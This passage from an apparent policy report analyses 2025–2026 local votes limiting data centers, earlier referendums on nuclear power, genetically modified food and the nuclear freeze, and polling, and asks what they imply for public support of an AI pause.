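The 40 victories are weaker evidence of national opinion than the total suggests. Ohio accounts for 21 of them, nine were advisory, and four came from Wilmington. If we drop the advisory questions and count Wilmington once, limits still won 28 of 29 binding decisions, 17 of them in Ohio. But we can infer little from these results about opinion in the many states where nobody voted on data centers.

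The Ohio campaigns weren't independent of each other either. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed statewide ban, helped with ten local charter amendments, and all ten passed, according to one of its founders in WCPO 9's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. The organizers in Mandan chose a 25-megawatt limit because petitions with that limit had survived in other places without a big legal challenge, according to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026).

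A larger problem is that most of these places are self-selected. Residents usually need to collect signatures to force a vote, so a town where few people object to a data center rarely holds one. Suppose half the towns in a state would support a limit and half would reject it, but residents only petition in the half that would support it. Limits would then win every vote, even though the state was evenly divided.

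Wilmington's rules made this effect especially strong. Opponents there needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor, which implies a turnout of about 3,200. They filed 1,529 signatures, equal to almost half of that turnout. When a referendum qualifies under such rules, the winning side is practically known in advance.

Petitions failed to reach the ballot for different reasons. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, which may mean that fewer people there objected. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives could not go to a referendum. In Mason, Michigan, the city council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, so a vote was unnecessary. If these votes had been held, the industry might have won some, but opponents would probably have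 won others.

National polls suggest that the local majorities for limits weren't caused by which places held votes. In the exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their area, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*, and CBS News found big majorities against one in every Senate battleground. These samples include people in towns that never held a vote. The local results, mostly between 65% and 87% for limits, are close to the national figure, although one might expect places with organized opposition to be well above it. Perhaps a real project wins over some people who would reject a hypothetical one, because it comes with jobs, tax revenue and a company that campaigns for it.

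### A full ban in Upper Sandusky

Nearly 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky, a small city in northwest Ohio, approved a charter amendment that bans all data centers within city limits, WOWO reports. Smartland Energy had proposed a project worth almost $1 billion, with a 150-megawatt gas power plant on 46 acres. It hoped to sell the electricity to a data center on the 100 acres next door. The company said it would not build or run the data center, and that any future user would need the city's approval.

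Residents therefore had no definite offer from a data center company to turn down. A voter worried about farmland could support the ban without giving up a known number of jobs or tax payment.

The vote in Trenton, in southwest Ohio, was a harder test of whether people would give up financial benefits to limit data centers, though its measure banned only centers above 25 megawatts. The city said data centers would pay for a year without its general fund property tax, a 30% discount on YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for schools. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the developer Prologis funded a group that canvassed, handed out yard signs and ran ads against the limit. The measure still passed with 80% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). The result blocked the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon center. Prologis, which was already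 preparing its own site, said the limit didn't apply to it.

The industry's campaign in Trenton lost by a wide margin. Voters may not have believed its promises, or may have thought they were small compared with living next to data centers for the rest of their lives.

### The rezonings in Wilmington

Wilmington's four measures would have changed four parcels from rural residential to light industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data center. About 80% of voters rejected each measure. The similar results suggest that people were voting on the project as a whole, which is a good reason to treat the four contests as one.

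Party loyalty can't explain this result. Trump had championed data centers, and he won about three-quarters of the 2024 vote in Clinton County, where Wilmington is the county seat. The city may be less Republican than the county. But even if he won only 60% there, at least 40% of the city's voters must have both supported him and rejected the rezoning (60 + 80 − 100), assuming that about the same people voted in both years. That would be two-thirds of his supporters in the city. Upper Sandusky is in Wyandot County, which is about as Republican, and its ban won almost as large a share of the vote.

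Organizers elsewhere also describe support from both parties. A member of the Piqua petition group said as many Democrats as Republicans had signed, according to K99.1 FM's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026). A Republican wrote the ordinance in Ottawa, Kansas, and campaigned for it with a Democrat.

### The exception in Harwood

Harwood is a town of about 900 people near Fargo. In September 2025, its council approved zoning changes and a building permit for a $3 billion data center. North Dakota Monitor's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025) describes the hearings before the approval as contentious. The developer, Applied Digital, started construction 21 days after residents first heard of the plan. Mayor Blake Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. He later said that without the agreement,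 Fargo would almost certainly have got the project and the tax revenue.

Michael Swartz, a software developer, responded by proposing an amendment to the town's charter that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large industrial projects. His group needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. On election day, 325 people voted against the amendment and 105 for it, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. The amendment received only 14 more votes than the group had collected signatures. The number of voters equaled about half the town's population, including children, so low turnout doesn't explain the defeat.

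The town expects about $1.65 million a year in property tax from the data center, six times everything it collected in 2024, Blueconomy reports. That is around $1,800 per resident. The amendment wouldn't have applied to the existing project, but a councilman warned that Applied Digital might respond by trying to remove its land from the town, taking the tax revenue with it. The regional chamber of commerce also claimed that passage would cost taxpayers $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One Went The* (2026), which cites Fortune's reporting. Swartz paid for his campaign himself.

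He also blamed the description on the ballot, which differed from what his group had submitted. He told The Straits Times that with that language, "even I would've voted no". Hankey said that the amendment covered any kind of large business and was not a referendum on data centers. He is probably right on that point, since voters could have opposed it because they thought it was badly written or too expensive for a small town.

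It's impossible to tell from one town which of these explanations mattered most. But it may be important that in both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun, local officials supported the project and the vote was partly about whether the town would get the most money from it. People who preferred no data center could reasonably have sided with the industry once they expected to have one anyway. Trenton shows that this doesn't always happen, because Prologis had started work there too.

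### What people were voting on

Some observers treat the results as a verdict on the AI industry. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, writes that communities "voted directly on their AI concerns". She quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks the ballot gave people a tangible way to fight back against technology companies. Residents can refuse to let a company build near their homes, even though they can't vote on what OpenAI trains.

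Tom's Hardware attributes the backlash to electricity bills, noise and other effects of buildings that use a lot of power, as well as to AI in general. WVXU's reporter Isabel Nissley found that people in several Ohio communities were already struggling to pay their bills and feared that electricity would get more expensive. The Cato Institute treats the votes as land-use decisions that communities are entitled to make, although it thinks some communities will be worse off economically.

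The measures support this local explanation. Someone who wanted to stop AI would have little reason to write a rule that allows any number of data centers below 25 megawatts. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ban, suggested putting one center of that size in her town and others in towns down the road. She wanted to spread the burden, and her plan would still allow plenty of computing.

Several organizers say they don't oppose AI. Angela Huffman, who campaigned against the project in Upper Sandusky, objects to tax incentives and to how little say residents get. Coweta County, Georgia, votes in January 2027 on a countywide ban on data centers. Kristin Wade helped collect signatures for that vote, even though she works in technology and considers data centers necessary. According to CBS News Atlanta's *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, she would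 rather put them on land that is already industrial than ban them, but she supports the measure because it would also reverse a rezoning near her home.

Organizers may not be typical of the people who vote with them. Someone who hates AI can support a 25-megawatt limit because nothing stricter is on the ballot, and an organizer who wants to win has a reason to sound moderate.

The exit poll gives a rough idea of how much the two attitudes overlap. In it, 76% of voters opposed a local data center and 57% expected AI to harm society. At least 33% must therefore have held both views (76 + 57 − 100), and at least 19% opposed a data center without expecting AI to do harm (76 − 57). So between 43% and 75% of the opponents expected AI to harm society, and both explanations of the local votes must apply to many people.

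Even people who held both views didn't necessarily vote against data centers because of AI. Only 13% of respondents in the August survey cited distrust of AI or its industry. Even if that is an undercount, fear of AI was probably not the main reason for most votes.

### What this means for an AI pause

None of the 41 measures restricted the training of AI models, and the most common size limit would still have allowed quite large training runs. With 10,000 chips, a company could reach the Sanders–Casar bill's training threshold in about twelve days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. Each chip would need roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, for a total of about 14 megawatts. Trenton and Ottawa still allow data centers of that size, so a company could use one to train a model that the bill would forbid.

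The limits would be a bigger obstacle to the newest models because companies want much larger sites for them, like the one Amazon planned in Trenton. If enough places adopted such limits, they could slow AI development even if no one had voted for a pause. But companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute points to Google's announced $15 billion data center expansion in Malaysia.

Voters would also give up different things under a pause. People in Trenton who voted for the limit lost a tax break and a cheaper gym, but they can still use the same chatbots as before, because developers can run them from other towns. Under a pause, they would have to wait for better models and any medical or economic benefits those models might bring. Many people might accept one of these sacrifices but not the other.

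A voter's opinion of a local data center reveals little about their opinion of an AI pause. Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived in Harwood for forty years, supported the data center there after the local electric cooperative assured him that it wouldn't raise bills. He said he did so because it was good for the town, not because he liked data centers or AI. He could easily support a pause, and Wade, who wants to keep a data center off rural land in Georgia, could easily oppose one.

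The votes show that people who complain about the industry can act on their complaints even when they have something to lose, which the polls had left in doubt. Voters in Trenton turned down specific benefits after a paid campaign, and voters in Piqua also removed the officials who had approved the project. Local politicians now have good reason to take opposition to data centers seriously. The votes are much less informative for a member of Congress deciding whether to support an AI pause, because nobody has yet asked these voters what they would give up for one.

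## Earlier referendums on restricting a technology

Voters have decided in past referendums whether to restrict nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Nobody has yet voted on an AI pause, so these votes are the best available guide to how one might go. Researchers have studied California's 2012 vote on genetically modified food especially closely, because its supporters led by 36 points in September and lost in November.

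### California's vote on labeling modified food

Proposition 37 would have required companies to label most genetically engineered food, with words such as "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" on packaged products. It would also have stopped them from calling such food "natural". The Legislative Analyst's Office explained to voters in *Proposition 37* (2012) that a no vote would leave California without any specific labeling requirement for such food.

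Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)* gives the official result and most of the polls, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* has the one from mid-October:

| Date in 2012 | Source | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 September | USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times | 61% | 25% | 14% |
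| 7–9 October | SurveyUSA | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| 7–10 October | California Business Roundtable | 48.3% | 40.2% | 11.5% |
| 15–21 October | USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 21–28 October | California Business Roundtable | 39.1% | 50.5% | 10.5% |
| 6 November | Official result | 48.6% | 51.4% | |

Truthout's *Support for California GMO Labeling Proposal Drops Following Industry-Funded Ad Blitz* (2012) cites a Pepperdine University poll in which support fell from 67% in mid-September to 48% and then 39%. The last two figures match the Business Roundtable's, so this is presumably the same poll series under another name.

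Opponents raised almost $45 million and supporters almost $11 million. Monsanto and other biotechnology companies paid for the opposition, along with food and drink makers such as Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé. Most of the supporters' money came from organic growers, retailers and consumer groups. The Los Angeles Times reported that in late October, after weeks of critical advertising, supporters were only then about to start their own television campaign.

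The following year, Washington State voted on a similar measure, Initiative 522. Its opponents raised more than any previous ballot campaign in the state, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington 2013 ballot measures*, and the supporters' lead shrank there too. The measure lost by 51.09% to 48.91%, or 38,046 votes, according to PCC Community Markets' *I-522 final stats* (2014). Oregon voters rejected labeling in 2002 and again in 2014, and Colorado voters also rejected it in 2014. Labeling lost all five of these statewide votes, but Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law without a referendum. In 2016, Congress replaced that law with a weaker national rule that lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan.

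### Why support for Proposition 37 fell

Opponents had four times as much money, which is the obvious explanation, but an experiment from before the vote suggests that their argument also worked better. In *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California’s Proposition 37*, McFadden and Lusk (2013) surveyed 1,003 Californians online in late September. They asked people how they would vote, randomly showed each person one of two real television ads, and asked again.

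Among the 503 people who saw the opponents' ad, the number planning to vote yes fell from 375 (75%) to 296 (59%). Among the 500 who saw the supporters' ad, it went from 381 to 379. The supporters might therefore have gained little from matching their opponents' budget without a better ad. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after one viewing, and such effects often fade within days.

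The successful ad attacked the measure's exemptions without arguing that modified food was safe. The supporters' ad linked the industry to tobacco companies and told people to distrust Monsanto. A voter could agree with that ad and still dislike the proposed law. Campaigners for an AI pause could easily make the same mistake, because distrust of AI companies is widespread and ads about it are easy to write.

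Opponents also said the measure would raise the average family's grocery bills by hundreds of dollars a year, while supporters said a label cost nothing. McFadden and Lusk asked people who planned to vote yes whether they still would if food prices rose by a randomly chosen percentage of up to 25%. Yes votes fell from 756 to 388, and more than 30% of even those given one of the lower figures changed their answer.

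But after the ads, when the question no longer mentioned a price increase, 623 of the original 756 supporters said yes. At least 235 of them must therefore have rejected the measure at the stated price and then returned to it. They apparently treated the price increase as hypothetical and didn't come to believe it. A claim about costs should therefore reduce support most when a campaign has the money to make it believable.

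The type of cost also affects support. State officials expected to spend between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million a year on enforcement. Most voters still supported the measure after hearing what it might cost the state, according to East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012). They were much less willing to pay more for groceries. Opponents of an AI pause would probably say little about a new agency's budget and a lot about jobs, prices and delayed medical treatments.

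### The text of the measure

The measure's wording was easy for opponents to attack. It defined "processed food" to include anything milled or pressed, and it banned the word "natural" on food that was either processed or genetically engineered under these definitions. A court could therefore have decided that olive oil from ordinary olives could not be called "natural". Supporters said they hadn't intended this, and they sued over the state's description of the problem. The draft description said the ban might apply to "all" processed foods regardless of genetic engineering, and the judge ordered officials to change "all" to "some".

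The measure exempted restaurant food, alcohol, and milk and meat from animals that had eaten modified feed. It also let anyone sue a seller without showing harm. Of the 21 newspaper editorials that Ballotpedia lists, 17 opposed it, including several that supported the idea of labels. The Contra Costa Times said the measure was supposedly a simple labeling law and wrote, "If that was all it did, we would be for it."

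Commentators disagreed about how much the drafting mattered. Food Safety News' *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail?* (2012) calls the "natural" provision carelessly worded and blames the organic companies that paid for much of the campaign and hoped to gain customers from it. Food Safety News' *Lies, Dirty Tricks and $45 Million Kill GMO Labeling in California*, written by a supporter, blames misleading ads and says that newspapers often repeated the industry's talking points. The two explanations overlap, because few voters would have heard about olive oil without the opponents' spending, which would have had to go toward a weaker argument if the text had been cleaner.

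In the USC polls, support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17, while the undecided share stayed at 14%. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from people who had been in favor, rather than from unsure voters defaulting to the status quo.

Undecided voters may still have determined the outcome, but the polls imply opposite results for how they voted. If everyone who had an opinion in USC's October poll kept it, the undecided voters split about two to one against the measure (9.4 points to 4.6). The same calculation with the Business Roundtable's last poll implies that nearly all of them voted yes. At least one of the polls was probably wrong about the voters who had already decided.

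Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of how a precinct voted. They projected that the same measure would have won a majority in only three states, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, and in Washington, D.C. The text of Proposition 37 claimed that more than 90% of the public wanted to know whether their food was genetically engineered, but people who want to know this may not support a particular law about it.

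The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. A labeling rule lets companies keep selling the product, while a pause would stop AI companies' most important work and so give them a much stronger reason to fight it. Proposition 37 would also have put duties on farmers, grocers and food makers throughout the state, whereas a pause on training very large models would directly affect only a few companies. That makes a pause easier to write without exemptions and harder to portray as an attack on small businesses.

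### What usually happens to an early lead

Many California propositions lose support during the campaign, though few lose such a large lead. In a preliminary draft, *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?*, Jarvis (2013) compared the first Field Poll on each of 89 propositions between 1998 and 2010 with the results. Among decided voters, the yes share fell by almost 11 percentage points on average. Support for Proposition 37 fell by 22 points, twice the average, from 71% of decided voters in USC's September poll to 48.6% in the election.

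Many voters start out undecided on these measures and end up voting no, and on some, like Proposition 37, supporters switch to no as well. With undecided voters included in the calculation, support on election day was on average only 1.4 points lower than in the first poll, but opposition was nearly 18 points higher.

If a poll finds 54% for an AI pause, 36% against and 10% undecided, supporters are 60% of those with an opinion, and an average decline would leave them with 49%. If it finds 60% for and 25% against, they start at 71% and would end with 60%. Initial opposition therefore matters almost as much as initial support. But results varied widely around the average in Jarvis's data, where 14 propositions did better than their first poll and 17 lost more than 20 points.

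An early lead in the polls predicts a proposition's result less reliably than an early deficit does. Jarvis found that 44% of the propositions with more than 50% support in the first poll failed. Of the 19 that started with more opponents than supporters, 15 failed. Jarvis discounts one of the four successes because the pollster used a different description from the one most voters saw.

CalMatters (2019) got similar results from about 80 measures in another pollster's surveys. Net support (the yes share minus the no share) fell by an average of 6.6 points a month. But 29% of the measures became more popular, and bond measures, which seldom face rich opponents, held steady or gained slightly. CalMatters also tested the theory that cautious voters default to no. If so, measures with many undecided voters should have lost more support than others, but they didn't.

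Money is a better explanation, although older studies often found that supporters' spending did little good. Those studies have a problem: campaigns spend the most when they expect to lose, so heavy spending and failure go together even if the spending helps. *Financing Direct Democracy*, by de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, addressed this by using instrumental variables to isolate differences in spending that came from something other than a measure's popularity. In data on California propositions from 1976 to 2004, they found that spending for an initiative raised its chance of passing and spending against it lowered it. Initiatives whose opponents spent more than twice as much as their supporters lost support twice as fast as those whose supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one, according to CalMatters' summary of what appears to be the same study.

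Two cases from 2014 fit this finding. In CapRadio's *Props 1, 47 in Good Shape; 45, 46 Stumbling* (2014), the pollster Mark DiCamillo said that a water bond and a measure to reduce some criminal sentences had kept their leads because neither faced a big opposition campaign. Both passed. Proposition 46, on the same ballot, combined drug tests for doctors with a higher cap on damages in malpractice suits. USC's *Support for Prop. 46 Drops Steeply as Voters Hear Initiative Details* (2014) reports that Californians supported it by wide margins until pollsters read them the details. It lost by about two to one.

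In KQED's *Marijuana Legalization, Tax Measures Draw Voter Support in New Poll*, Mark Baldassare, who ran one of the state's main polling organizations, said that for support to decline dramatically, the no side needs substantial resources and a case that "resonates with voters". Opponents of an AI pause would certainly have the resources. It is more doubtful that their case would resonate, since voters in Trenton, Ohio, limited data centers despite the industry's campaign.

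British referendums show a tendency similar to California's. Before the 2016 vote on European Union membership, Stephen Fisher and Alan Renwick wrote for LSE that when opinion moved in the last four weeks of earlier campaigns, it typically moved away from change. But Britain then voted to leave, even though the government and most large companies had warned about the costs, so unsure voters don't always choose the status quo.

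### Switzerland's moratoriums and bans

If opponents can defeat a restriction by attacking its costs, a temporary or narrow version should be easier to pass. The Swiss have voted on both kinds, sometimes on the same day. Citizens there can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and the amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the country. These are the official results of the main votes on nuclear power and genetic engineering:

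| Year | Proposal | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No more nuclear plants | 45.0% | Rejected |
| 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants | 54.5% | Accepted |
| 1990 | Nuclear phase-out | 47.1% | Rejected |
| 1998 | Broad limits on genetic engineering | 33.3% | Rejected |
| 2003 | Ten more years of the nuclear moratorium, with limits on old plants | 41.6% | Rejected |
| 2003 | Nuclear phase-out | 33.7% | Rejected |
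| 2005 | Five-year moratorium on genetic engineering in farming | 55.7% | Accepted |
| 2016 | Faster nuclear phase-out with fixed closing dates | 45.8% | Rejected |
| 2017 | Energy law that includes a ban on new nuclear plants | 58.2% | Accepted |

The two votes on 23 September 1990 allow the clearest comparison, because the same people voted on both proposals, four years after the Chernobyl accident. The moratorium received 7.4 percentage points more support than the phase-out, enough for it to pass while the phase-out failed. Most voters probably gave the same answer to both questions. Otherwise the gap would have been larger, unless many people voted for the phase-out and against the moratorium, which seems unlikely.

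In 2003, when Chernobyl was a more distant memory, the moratorium again did better than the phase-out, by 7.9 points, but both anti-nuclear proposals lost. A moratorium therefore seems to attract about eight points more support than a phase-out, which changes the result only if opinion is already closely divided.

Even these pairs don't isolate the effect of a time limit. The 1990 moratorium applied only to new plants, while the phase-out would also have closed the ones already supplying electricity. Voters may have cared more about keeping that supply than about the ten-year limit. The 1984 proposal was closer to the 1990 moratorium in scope but had no end date, and it received 9.5 percentage points less support. But the Chernobyl accident happened between the two votes and could account for the whole difference.

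The moratorium also changed very little for voters. After years of protests, the utilities had already given up on Kaiseraugst, their most disputed planned plant, and no other new plant was close to construction. A pause on advanced AI would interrupt projects on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars and affect products many voters use every day. An AI pause that left existing models available would resemble the Swiss moratorium more than the phase-out, but its opponents would have much more to lose than the Swiss utilities did.

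The 22-point difference between the votes on genetic engineering is a poor test of whether people prefer temporary limits. The 1998 proposal would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Researchers use genetically modified animals to study diseases, and Switzerland has a large pharmaceutical industry. Scientists, including Nobel laureates, marched against the proposal, and drug companies funded a large campaign. Swiss campaigns didn't have to disclose their finances at the time, so the published spending figures are estimates. The government had also promised stricter legislation, so worried voters could reject the initiative and still expect tighter rules.

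The 2005 moratorium did not cover medicine or laboratory research. Swiss farmers weren't growing genetically modified crops commercially, and many supported the proposal because they wanted to sell their food as free of genetic engineering. The proposal won in every canton, even though the government had recommended a no vote. The five-year limit probably helped, but a permanent ban might well have passed too, since farmers weren't growing these crops anyway.

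A measure's scope therefore seems to matter at least as much as its duration. For AI, this would favor a measure that stops the training of the largest new models over one that also covers medical research or existing chatbots. But the companies expect to make their money from the largest models, so a narrow measure wouldn't divide the opposition as effectively as the Swiss one did.

The aftermath of the two successful votes might lead both sides to distrust the word "temporary". The nuclear moratorium expired in 2000, as promised, and voters refused to renew it three years later. Parliament has extended the farming moratorium several times, most recently to the end of 2030. The government had funded a national research program to study the risks during the first five years. In 2012 the researchers reported no health or environmental risks peculiar to genetic engineering, but parliament kept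 the moratorium. That offers little reassurance to people who want an AI pause to end when researchers solve a safety problem, though it could encourage supporters of a long halt.

### Permanent restrictions that won

Voters have approved some strict measures. The 2017 Swiss energy law, which bans new nuclear plants indefinitely, won a larger share of the vote than the 1990 moratorium. The vote came after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the government supported the law. The law also subsidized renewable energy, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted the ban itself.

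Austria went further in 1978, when 50.5% voted against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament then banned nuclear power. Voters had rejected a plant the country had already paid for, contrary to what one would expect from status quo bias or concern about costs. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives who favored nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election by a larger margin.

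Voters in Mendocino County, California, approved a ban on growing genetically modified crops in March 2004 with about 57% of the vote, although the pesticide and seed industry greatly outspent the ban's supporters. Grape growers and organic farmers had an economic reason to want the ban, and as in Switzerland, few local people would lose anything from it.

California's 1976 vote on nuclear power supports the usual view. Proposition 15 would have restricted new and existing plants unless the legislature was satisfied with their safety and companies accepted full liability for accidents. It lost by about two to one. Days before the vote, the legislature passed a milder law that stopped the approval of new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. That condition is still unmet half a century later. The law has no fixed end date, so it could have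 become a brief delay or a permanent ban, depending on how quickly somebody found a solution. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also has no fixed end date, but its end depends on a government department writing rules.

The strict measures that won have little in common politically, but in each case most voters could expect their daily lives to change little. Austria had other sources of electricity, and shoppers in Mendocino could still buy food made with modified crops. People who already use AI at work might find a permanent limit on better models harder to ignore.

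### The nuclear freeze

A vote to halt an arms race is closer in purpose to an AI pause than a vote on power plants or food is. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters of this "nuclear freeze" put it on ballots across the country. Wisconsin approved it in September 1982. Of the nine states that voted on it on 2 November, all but Arizona approved it, as did Washington, D.C., and many cities and counties. About 60% of all who voted on the question were in favor.

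The nuclear freeze votes couldn't bind the federal government. California's Proposition 12, which passed with 52%, only required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials, asking the government to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union halt their nuclear weapons programs "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides". The Reagan administration argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, but no industry financed an opposition campaign comparable to the one against Proposition 37.

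The wording matters because Americans who wanted a joint freeze didn't necessarily want their own country to stop first. In a May 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll, about seven in ten supported a freeze, but most opposed it when asked to suppose that the Soviet Union would end up stronger or that either side could cheat without detection. In *Polling on the Issues* (1991), J. Michael Hogan and Ted Smith criticized the common claim that the polls showed a strong public consensus for the freeze. They thought many respondents had approved of a vague idea without considering the details.

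Their criticism is persuasive about the details, but the ballot questions did state the two most important conditions, that the freeze be mutual and verifiable. Voters could reasonably support that and leave the rest to negotiators. The results are therefore decent evidence that Americans in 1982 would have welcomed an agreement with the Soviet Union, but not that they would have supported a unilateral halt, which is how the Sanders–Casar bill would begin.

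The votes had some influence in Congress. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. On 4 May 1983, after the referendums and an election in which Democrats gained 26 seats, it passed one by 278 to 149. The new members explain part of that change, but sponsors also had to accept amendments that linked the freeze to later reductions in weapons. Members could please voters by supporting the resolution without giving up any particular weapon, and three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile that the freeze would have stopped. The Republican Senate set the freeze aside in October.

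In the 1984 presidential election, the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, supported the nuclear freeze and Ronald Reagan opposed it. Reagan won 49 states, including all nine that had voted for the freeze in 1982. In Massachusetts, nearly three-quarters of voters had supported the freeze, and 51% chose Reagan two years later. If roughly the same people voted both times, at least about a quarter of the electorate (74 + 51 − 100), or about half of Reagan's voters there, must have voted for both the freeze and Reagan.

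People who sincerely supported a nuclear freeze could still vote for Reagan in 1984, because the economy was growing strongly and they had to choose a president for everything he did. Reagan had also softened his language, giving a speech that January about reducing the risk of nuclear war. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure, including the freeze movement, had helped push his administration toward negotiations. If so, the movement influenced policy without defeating the president, though the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

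The comparison with AI is weakest on money and everyday life. The government bought nuclear weapons with taxes, and people didn't use them for everyday tasks, as they use AI to write emails or diagnose illnesses. A freeze was likely to save money, whereas an AI pause would lose investors money and might harm patients. Voters in 1982 also knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima, so supporters didn't have to convince them that the danger was real. A binding AI pause is therefore unlikely to do as well as an advisory vote on the freeze, unless a serious accident happens first.

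### Sweden's three options

Most of these votes offered a yes or a no. Sweden offered three answers on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The country had six reactors in operation and six more finished or under construction. The political parties disagreed about what to do with them and drafted three proposals, called lines:

| Option | Main backers | Policy | Share |
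|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Complete and use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for power allows | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with energy saving and public ownership of major new power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Build no more, and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |
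| Blank votes | | | 3.3% |

About three-quarters of eligible Swedes voted in the advisory 1980 referendum on nuclear power. Two of the options, Lines 1 and 2, had identical main texts, but Line 2 had extra conditions on the back of the ballot paper. These included public ownership of power plants, which the Moderates couldn't accept, so they had their own option, Line 1. Two groups that agreed about reactors voted for different options because they disagreed about who should own power plants.

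Three different claims can be drawn from these numbers. The strictest option, Line 3, nearly came first, finishing only about 22,000 votes behind Line 2. A clear majority, 58%, voted for Line 1 or Line 2, and so for completing the twelve reactors. And 97% voted for a line that promised to end nuclear power eventually. The third claim is the most misleading, because no line would have kept nuclear power for good. Voters who wanted to keep it had to choose Line 1 or Line 2, or hand in a blank ballot.

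A different ballot could have produced a different winner. Line 3 would presumably have lost a simple yes-or-no vote by about 58% to 39%, since the other two lines agreed on building more reactors. But if the Social Democrats had not offered their own line, Line 3 would have needed only a quarter of Line 2's voters (9.7 of their 39.1 points) to beat Line 1. This was plausible because many Social Democrats disliked nuclear power, and some might have found it hard to vote with the conservatives. The party's middle option kept those voters away from the strictest one.

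A ballot on AI could have the same effect. It might offer a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause until a regulator adopts safety rules, and safety rules without any pause. If the first two options split the vote of people who want to stop AI development for now, the third could win with 40%, and companies could say that voters had chosen to continue. Letting voters rank the options would reduce this problem, as would asking first whether to stop development at all and then for how long. Neither would help people whose preferred policy was missing from the ballot, like the Swedish voters who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently.

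After the vote, the Swedish parliament decided to complete the twelve reactors and close all of them by 2010. The winning option didn't give a date, so parliament based it on the expected lifetime of the newest reactors. The first reactor closed in 1999. In 2010, the deadline for closing the last one, parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Six of the original twelve are still running.

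Sweden's example may be less relevant to a country where the parties haven't taken settled positions on AI. Swedish voters could rely on the party names attached to each line, and many probably did so without studying the text. Voters choosing among three AI policies in an American state might have no such guide, and would depend more on the official description and on whichever campaign reached them first. The Swedes were also voting on a known number of reactors, whose lifetimes engineers could estimate. A "temporary" or "gradual" option for AI would be much harder to define, because nobody knows how capable the models will be when the period ends.

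## Testing support for a specific policy without a vote

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. They first chose between no regulation and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is in effect an AI pause. The ban was preferred by 63% and no regulation by 17%. When the same people chose between the ban and mandatory safety standards, 66% preferred the standards and 21% the ban.

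A campaign for a pause could accurately quote the 63%, and its opponents the 21%. Pollsters, economists and governments can ask people about a specific policy in several ways without holding an election, but the answers depend on the alternatives offered, what people know and what they think the policy would cost them.

### Polls that state a trade-off

Gallup surveyed American adults in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology. Respondents chose whether the government should "maintain" its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if development slowed, or put speed first, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

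Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, and the word "maintain" may have raised support by implying that the country already has such rules. Support was lower when a poll asked about adding oversight. In Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. The Bullfinch Group interviewed 1,700 registered voters that September, according to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*. The poll's sponsor campaigns for regulation, so its bias probably doesn't explain why support was 23 points lower than in Gallup's poll.

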